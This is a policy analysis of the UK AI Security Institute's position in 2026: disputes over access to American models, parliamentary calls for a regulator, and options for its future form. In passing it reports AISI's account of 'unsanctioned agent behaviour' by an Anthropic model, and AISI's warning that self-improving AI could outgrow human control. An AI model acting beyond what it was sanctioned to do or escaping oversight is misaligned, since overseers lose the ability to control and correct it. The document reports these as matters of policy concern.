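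Irving also used to think that most safety research fitted better inside AI companies, which have the largest models and the fullest access to them. He now calls that "a bad take" because companies tend to pursue a narrow range of similar ideas. He thinks some of AISI's work is good because it happens in government, and some is good simply because AISI is an independent group of talented researchers.

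Members of Parliament have found AISI harder to deal with. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI took until September to confirm a meeting his committee had requested in July, and then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI had changed its director and its department that summer, which may explain the delay. AISI was still careless, because a committee of MPs is one of the few bodies that could defend it in public if a prime minister turned against it.

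### Access to American models

Ministers have usually not said which models AISI tests before release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing.

Ministers said more when the news was good. In June, one told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to test the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

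The trouble became public in early September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete confirmed that AISI did not have the model and said Anthropic had restricted it to a group of American organisations. He pointed out AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Kelly notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. A better explanation for the reported withholding than a connection to that account soon emerged.

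On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the American government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies".

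The Americans had a reasonable motive. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a model that is very good at finding security flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials wanted to secure those systems before partners got the model. The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the American review of Astra must have finished in time for AISI to test it, and the policy may only delay AISI's access. But a delay can do as much damage as a refusal if the American review lasts until the day of release, because AISI can then no longer find a problem before the public has the model.

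WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the American government. According to The Indian Express, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the companies in the reported White House request, so his announcement shows that AISI was testing new models, but not that it had Mythos 5.1 or that the American policy had changed. He also said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about whether any arrangement would last.

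GDS also depended on organisations that did not want to cooperate, but a determined minister could overrule them because they were British departments. British ministers have no such authority over the White House, but Burnham can bargain with it. AISI's skills are also useful to the Americans, whose own testing body is much smaller. This gives AISI some protection, though less than it would get from a sponsor with authority over the organisations it depends on.

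### What Burnham asked of AISI in November

On 30 November 2026 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. A few days earlier a cyber attack, apparently aided by AI, had forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and relied heavily on a letter from AISI, which he had asked the institute to publish that afternoon.

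AISI's main concern in the letter was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better versions of themselves without human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. AISI thought AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain". According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, it added that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems.

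Burnham also gave AISI the jobs of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and helping other countries check the safety of advanced models. He offered its expertise to AI companies for independent evaluation and asked them to work with it on the standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out these commitments and announces a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November.

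AISI is far from declining. The prime minister has made its judgement the basis of a major foreign policy, and the letter fits well with its founding mission of minimising surprise. But AISI's public standing now depends partly on a political campaign. If the compact fails, or a later prime minister finds the warnings exaggerated, opponents can treat AISI as part of Burnham's programme, just as the coalition treated the Delivery Unit as part of Labour's.

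AISI's more immediate difficulty is with the US government. It has to draft international standards that Donald Trump is likely to oppose, since he has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and his officials have a say in when it can test American models.

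## Organisational forms the institute could take

AISI could stay in the Cabinet Office, merge into the AI Taskforce or a department, join the intelligence agencies, become a statutory body or leave government. At present a prime minister can close or move it without asking Parliament, and AI companies can refuse it access to their models. A new form could solve one of these problems without solving the other.

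### Staying at the centre of government

By default, AISI will stay where it is. The main advantage of staying is that it is close to the prime minister, who can bargain for access to American models on its behalf.

In June 2026 Donald Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and British users lost access for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence write that AISI lost its access too. They propose "compute for access" deals, in which Britain would offer American companies favourable terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. Such an offer would involve energy, planning and foreign policy, so it would probably need the prime minister's authority.

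AISI would keep its hiring exemptions, but its position would depend on the prime minister's interest. The Delivery Unit lost its place at the centre of government when a new government disliked what it stood for.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had a milder version of this experience. The Trump administration reorganised it, and *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources told The New York Times it had been "sidelined". By May 2026 the White House was considering having intelligence and cyber security officials oversee the review of new models, so an expert unit can lose its most important work to other officials even if it stays open.

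### Absorption into the AI Taskforce or a department

A merger between the institute and the AI Taskforce would probably come from a reorganisation, as i.AI's merger with GDS did. A prime minister who received conflicting advice on AI from the two teams might decide to keep only one.

Coleman and Lawrence want the taskforce to have its own protected budget and the power to direct departments. They see AISI as a partner that could lead some of the taskforce's work, such as developing technology to check whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. If the taskforce got those powers, AISI would gain influence over other departments by joining it.

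But the taskforce also exists to spread the use of AI and help the economy grow. If it were negotiating with Anthropic over a data centre, it would have a reason to play down a bad test result for one of Anthropic's models. Even if it published the result in full, outsiders might doubt that it had. AISI would also join a body that officials expect to be temporary.

A department could absorb AISI instead, most likely the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, where Narayan, the AI minister, already holds his second post. As at i.AI, someone outside the team could then gain a large say over its work. That person could have other priorities and decide which risks AISI studied. AISI might also lose its name, as NHSX did.

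### Closer union with GCHQ

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and public bodies on cyber security, is the best British example of a technical unit that has lasted inside a larger organisation. It opened in October 2016 as part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and combined GCHQ's information security arm with smaller cyber teams from elsewhere in government. It has kept the same name and much the same job through five changes of prime minister and the departure of its first chief executive, Ciaran Martin, in 2020.

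No Act of Parliament created the NCSC as a separate body, but the law has set out the functions of its parent, GCHQ, since 1994, and no government is likely to abolish GCHQ. The NCSC therefore owes much of its security to being part of GCHQ. It is only weak evidence about start-up units, because it began with hundreds of staff and took over work that GCHQ had done for decades.

AISI already works with the NCSC. In October 2026 the government was consulting both bodies on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A serious AI-assisted cyber attack could persuade ministers to merge the two.

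As part of GCHQ, AISI would gain easier access to secret intelligence and perhaps to American models. One option the White House considered in May would give the National Security Agency, GCHQ's closest American partner, a role in reviewing those models. Hiring would be easier in one respect, because the legal duty to recruit by open competition does not apply to GCHQ.

Moving AISI into GCHQ would be much harder in other respects. GCHQ requires British citizenship and its most thorough security vetting, which can take months, so some of AISI's foreign researchers might not be eligible to stay. AISI's grants for alignment research would also fit awkwardly in an intelligence agency, although the NCSC shows that part of GCHQ can publish a good deal.

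Parliament would also find it harder to supervise AISI if it moved into GCHQ, which is exempt from freedom of information law. GCHQ answers mainly to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which does much of its work in private. The move could also break up AISI's mix of people, as happened when permanent bodies took over the Vaccine Taskforce's work.

### What the parliamentary committees want

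MPs worried about AISI's lack of powers before the disputes of 2026. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* describes a 2024 report in which a committee of MPs warned that AISI might struggle to get models before release because it could not compel companies to provide them. The committee also wanted AISI to name the models it had tested and summarise the results.

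That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to make AISI a statutory body. According to Parliament's transcript, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights a year later that the consultation on the promised AI bill was late and that its scope would probably be very narrow. There was still no bill when Burnham took office.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence on AI safety on 13 October 2026. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But they used different safety thresholds, and each judged whether its own models met them, according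 to an account of the inquiry by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI's work but finds that it has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and on AISI's ability to attract talent. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

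The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training, block a model's release or suspend a service.

It argues for keeping the two bodies apart on grounds of accountability. Ministers should decide how much risk society will accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI should supply the technical evidence, and the regulator should enforce the limits. According to SCL, the committee thinks companies and the public are entitled to know who sets each limit and on what evidence, how they can challenge it, and who acts when a company breaks it. If AISI did all three jobs, a company that disputed a test would have to complain to the organisation that had run it.

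The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called, on 14 September, for a single AI regulator. This regulator would set codes of practice and impose sanctions (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It could also test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, in *AI & Human Rights*). Its work would overlap with AISI's much more than that of the business committee's proposed regulator, which could lead to a merger between it and AISI.

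Ludlam and colleagues, who are lawyers, doubt that one body could understand AI in every field from healthcare to legal services. Existing regulators told the human rights committee much the same in February. At least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI, and those that gave evidence preferred a body that would coordinate them, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, replied that nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. Her comparison works better for the specialised job of testing frontier models than for regulating every use of AI.

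### The government's response

The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November. Ludlam and colleagues' article, dated 17 November, describes the reply as still to come. By convention, the reply to the business committee is due in January 2027.

Ministers' other statements suggest they are open to legislation but in no hurry. In August Narayan said he would consider making pre-release testing compulsory if necessary, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

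The government has also rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office argued that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because others could still develop or misuse the systems abroad. The same argument would apply to some of the powers that the business committee wants for its regulator.

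The next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, is unlikely before late 2027, according to Mondaq. A new regulator could therefore hardly start work before 2028, and the next general election is due by August 2029.

### Should AISI itself be the regulator?

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed making AISI an independent regulator with power to set and enforce safety standards, the opposite of the business committee's plan. ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Alex Sobel, chair of the human rights committee, introduced the bill in September.

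A practical advantage of ControlAI's plan is that AISI already employs many of the few people who can test the most advanced models. A separate regulator would either compete with AISI for them or rely on AISI's judgement.

The nuclear industry's experience is an argument for separating the study of risks from enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) credits INPO with improving safety because it concentrates on learning about risks and leaves punishment to others. The article's writer sits on INPO's advisory board, so he is not neutral. INPO also worked alongside a government regulator with legal powers, so companies could not simply ignore what it learned.

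Companies have voluntarily given AISI a lot of access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that included "deep system access". A company might reveal less to a tester that could fine it or delay its product. The company could comply with the law by handing over a model and answering only the questions it had to.

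The committee's plan would reduce this problem but not remove it. If the regulator uses AISI's findings in its decisions, companies will know that speaking frankly to AISI could lead to a suspension. Parliament could limit this by specifying which findings AISI must pass on, such as evidence of immediate danger, and letting it keep other research confidential.

Separation could also threaten AISI's survival, as the mergers of NHSX and i.AI suggest. A regulator with legal powers would need testers, and a future minister could reasonably ask why the government was paying for two testing teams.

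### Permanence without slower hiring

AISI could become a statutory body without becoming a regulator. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds scientific research with a high risk of failure, shows how a statute can protect flexibility.

Parliament passed the Act that created ARIA in 2022, after the agency's main champion, Boris Johnson's chief adviser Dominic Cummings, had left Downing Street in November 2020. The Act gave ARIA its own legal identity and exempted it from freedom of information law and the usual procurement rules. ARIA's staff are not civil servants, so it can hire outside the civil service's recruitment and pay rules. Ministers cannot use their power under the Act to dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act passed, although a government with a majority could repeal the Act sooner.

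Parliament can still scrutinise ARIA despite the agency's exemptions. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, gave evidence to MPs in April 2025, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Committee oral evidence* (2025).

A statute therefore need not slow AISI's hiring. It could even replace the temporary exemptions that AISI negotiates with the Civil Service Commission. The slowness and caution that people associate with statutory bodies come largely from their powers over others. A regulator that can block a product has to consult on its rules, hear the company's side and be ready to defend its decision in court. ARIA only gives out money, so it needs much less of this.

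ARIA is a limited guide to AISI's prospects, however. It is too young to show whether the Act that created it will protect it in the long run, and, unlike AISI, it does not need companies' secrets to do its job. Ministers might also be less willing to exempt AISI from transparency rules, since the public has an obvious interest in its findings.

A statute would not protect AISI's budget either. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is a statutory body, but its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair told MPs was equivalent to a 35% cut. A government that lost interest in AISI could leave its statute in place and let inflation reduce the value of its budget.

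Compulsory access would help most when a company did not want to cooperate. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, and many companies would probably comply to keep their British customers. But ministers might hesitate to enforce the condition, because a ban would also cut British businesses and cyber defenders off from the best models.

British law could do even less when the American government was the obstacle. If another round of export controls made it illegal to give AISI a model, Anthropic could hardly break American law to obey a British regulator. If the White House only asked informally, a company with a legal duty to AISI would at least have a reason to refuse, though it might still rather displease the British government than the American one.

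The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes a dispute about timing, because a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed but safety standards and the science behind them are still immature. That immaturity is a better reason to delay detailed rules than to delay a statute for AISI, whose job is to improve the science. A short Act could give AISI a legal identity, control over its own hiring and a duty to publish, and leave powers over companies to a later bill.

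### Could AISI leave government?

A spin-out would free AISI from civil service pay scales and let it earn money from clients, as it did for BIT. Demand for testing is growing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and the business committee thinks Britain could export AI assurance, the checking of AI systems for customers. If AISI lost a sponsor or had its budget cut, its staff could find this market attractive.

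Unlike BIT, AISI needs secret information and state authority. Secrecy is probably the easier problem for a private AISI, since defence contractors routinely handle classified material. But the government would decide what to share, and might share less if the institute also worked for foreign clients.

State authority would be harder to replace, because it probably helped AISI get early access to models such as Mythos. A private AISI would compete with other independent evaluators, who told MPs that they have no guaranteed access to models. It would also have more difficulty negotiating with the White House, and ministers might take its warnings less seriously.

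Money is the most serious problem. AI developers would be the richest clients for a testing company, and a tester that depended on their fees would have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments issued by the banks that paid them. Hatheway sees a subtler version of this in AI research, where academics rely on companies for computing power, which gives the companies influence over the questions academics ask.

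The nuclear institute suggests that an inspector can take industry money and still do its job well. But nuclear companies believed that an accident at one firm would destroy public confidence in all of them, and it is unclear whether AI companies see their interests the same way.

Another model is FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the AI industry and the Trump administration might agree on a similar body for AI. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay its fees, so they cannot respond to a harsh decision by hiring a more lenient competitor. A British version would need a law to make AI companies pay and to guarantee access, so the spin-out would depend on Parliament as much as a statutory body would.

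The government could instead remain the main client, but AISI would then depend on ministers for its income without being close enough to advise them every day. A partial spin-out is more plausible. A company or charity could take over routine testing or the maintenance of Inspect, AISI's free testing software, while AISI stayed in government and kept its classified work and direct access to ministers.
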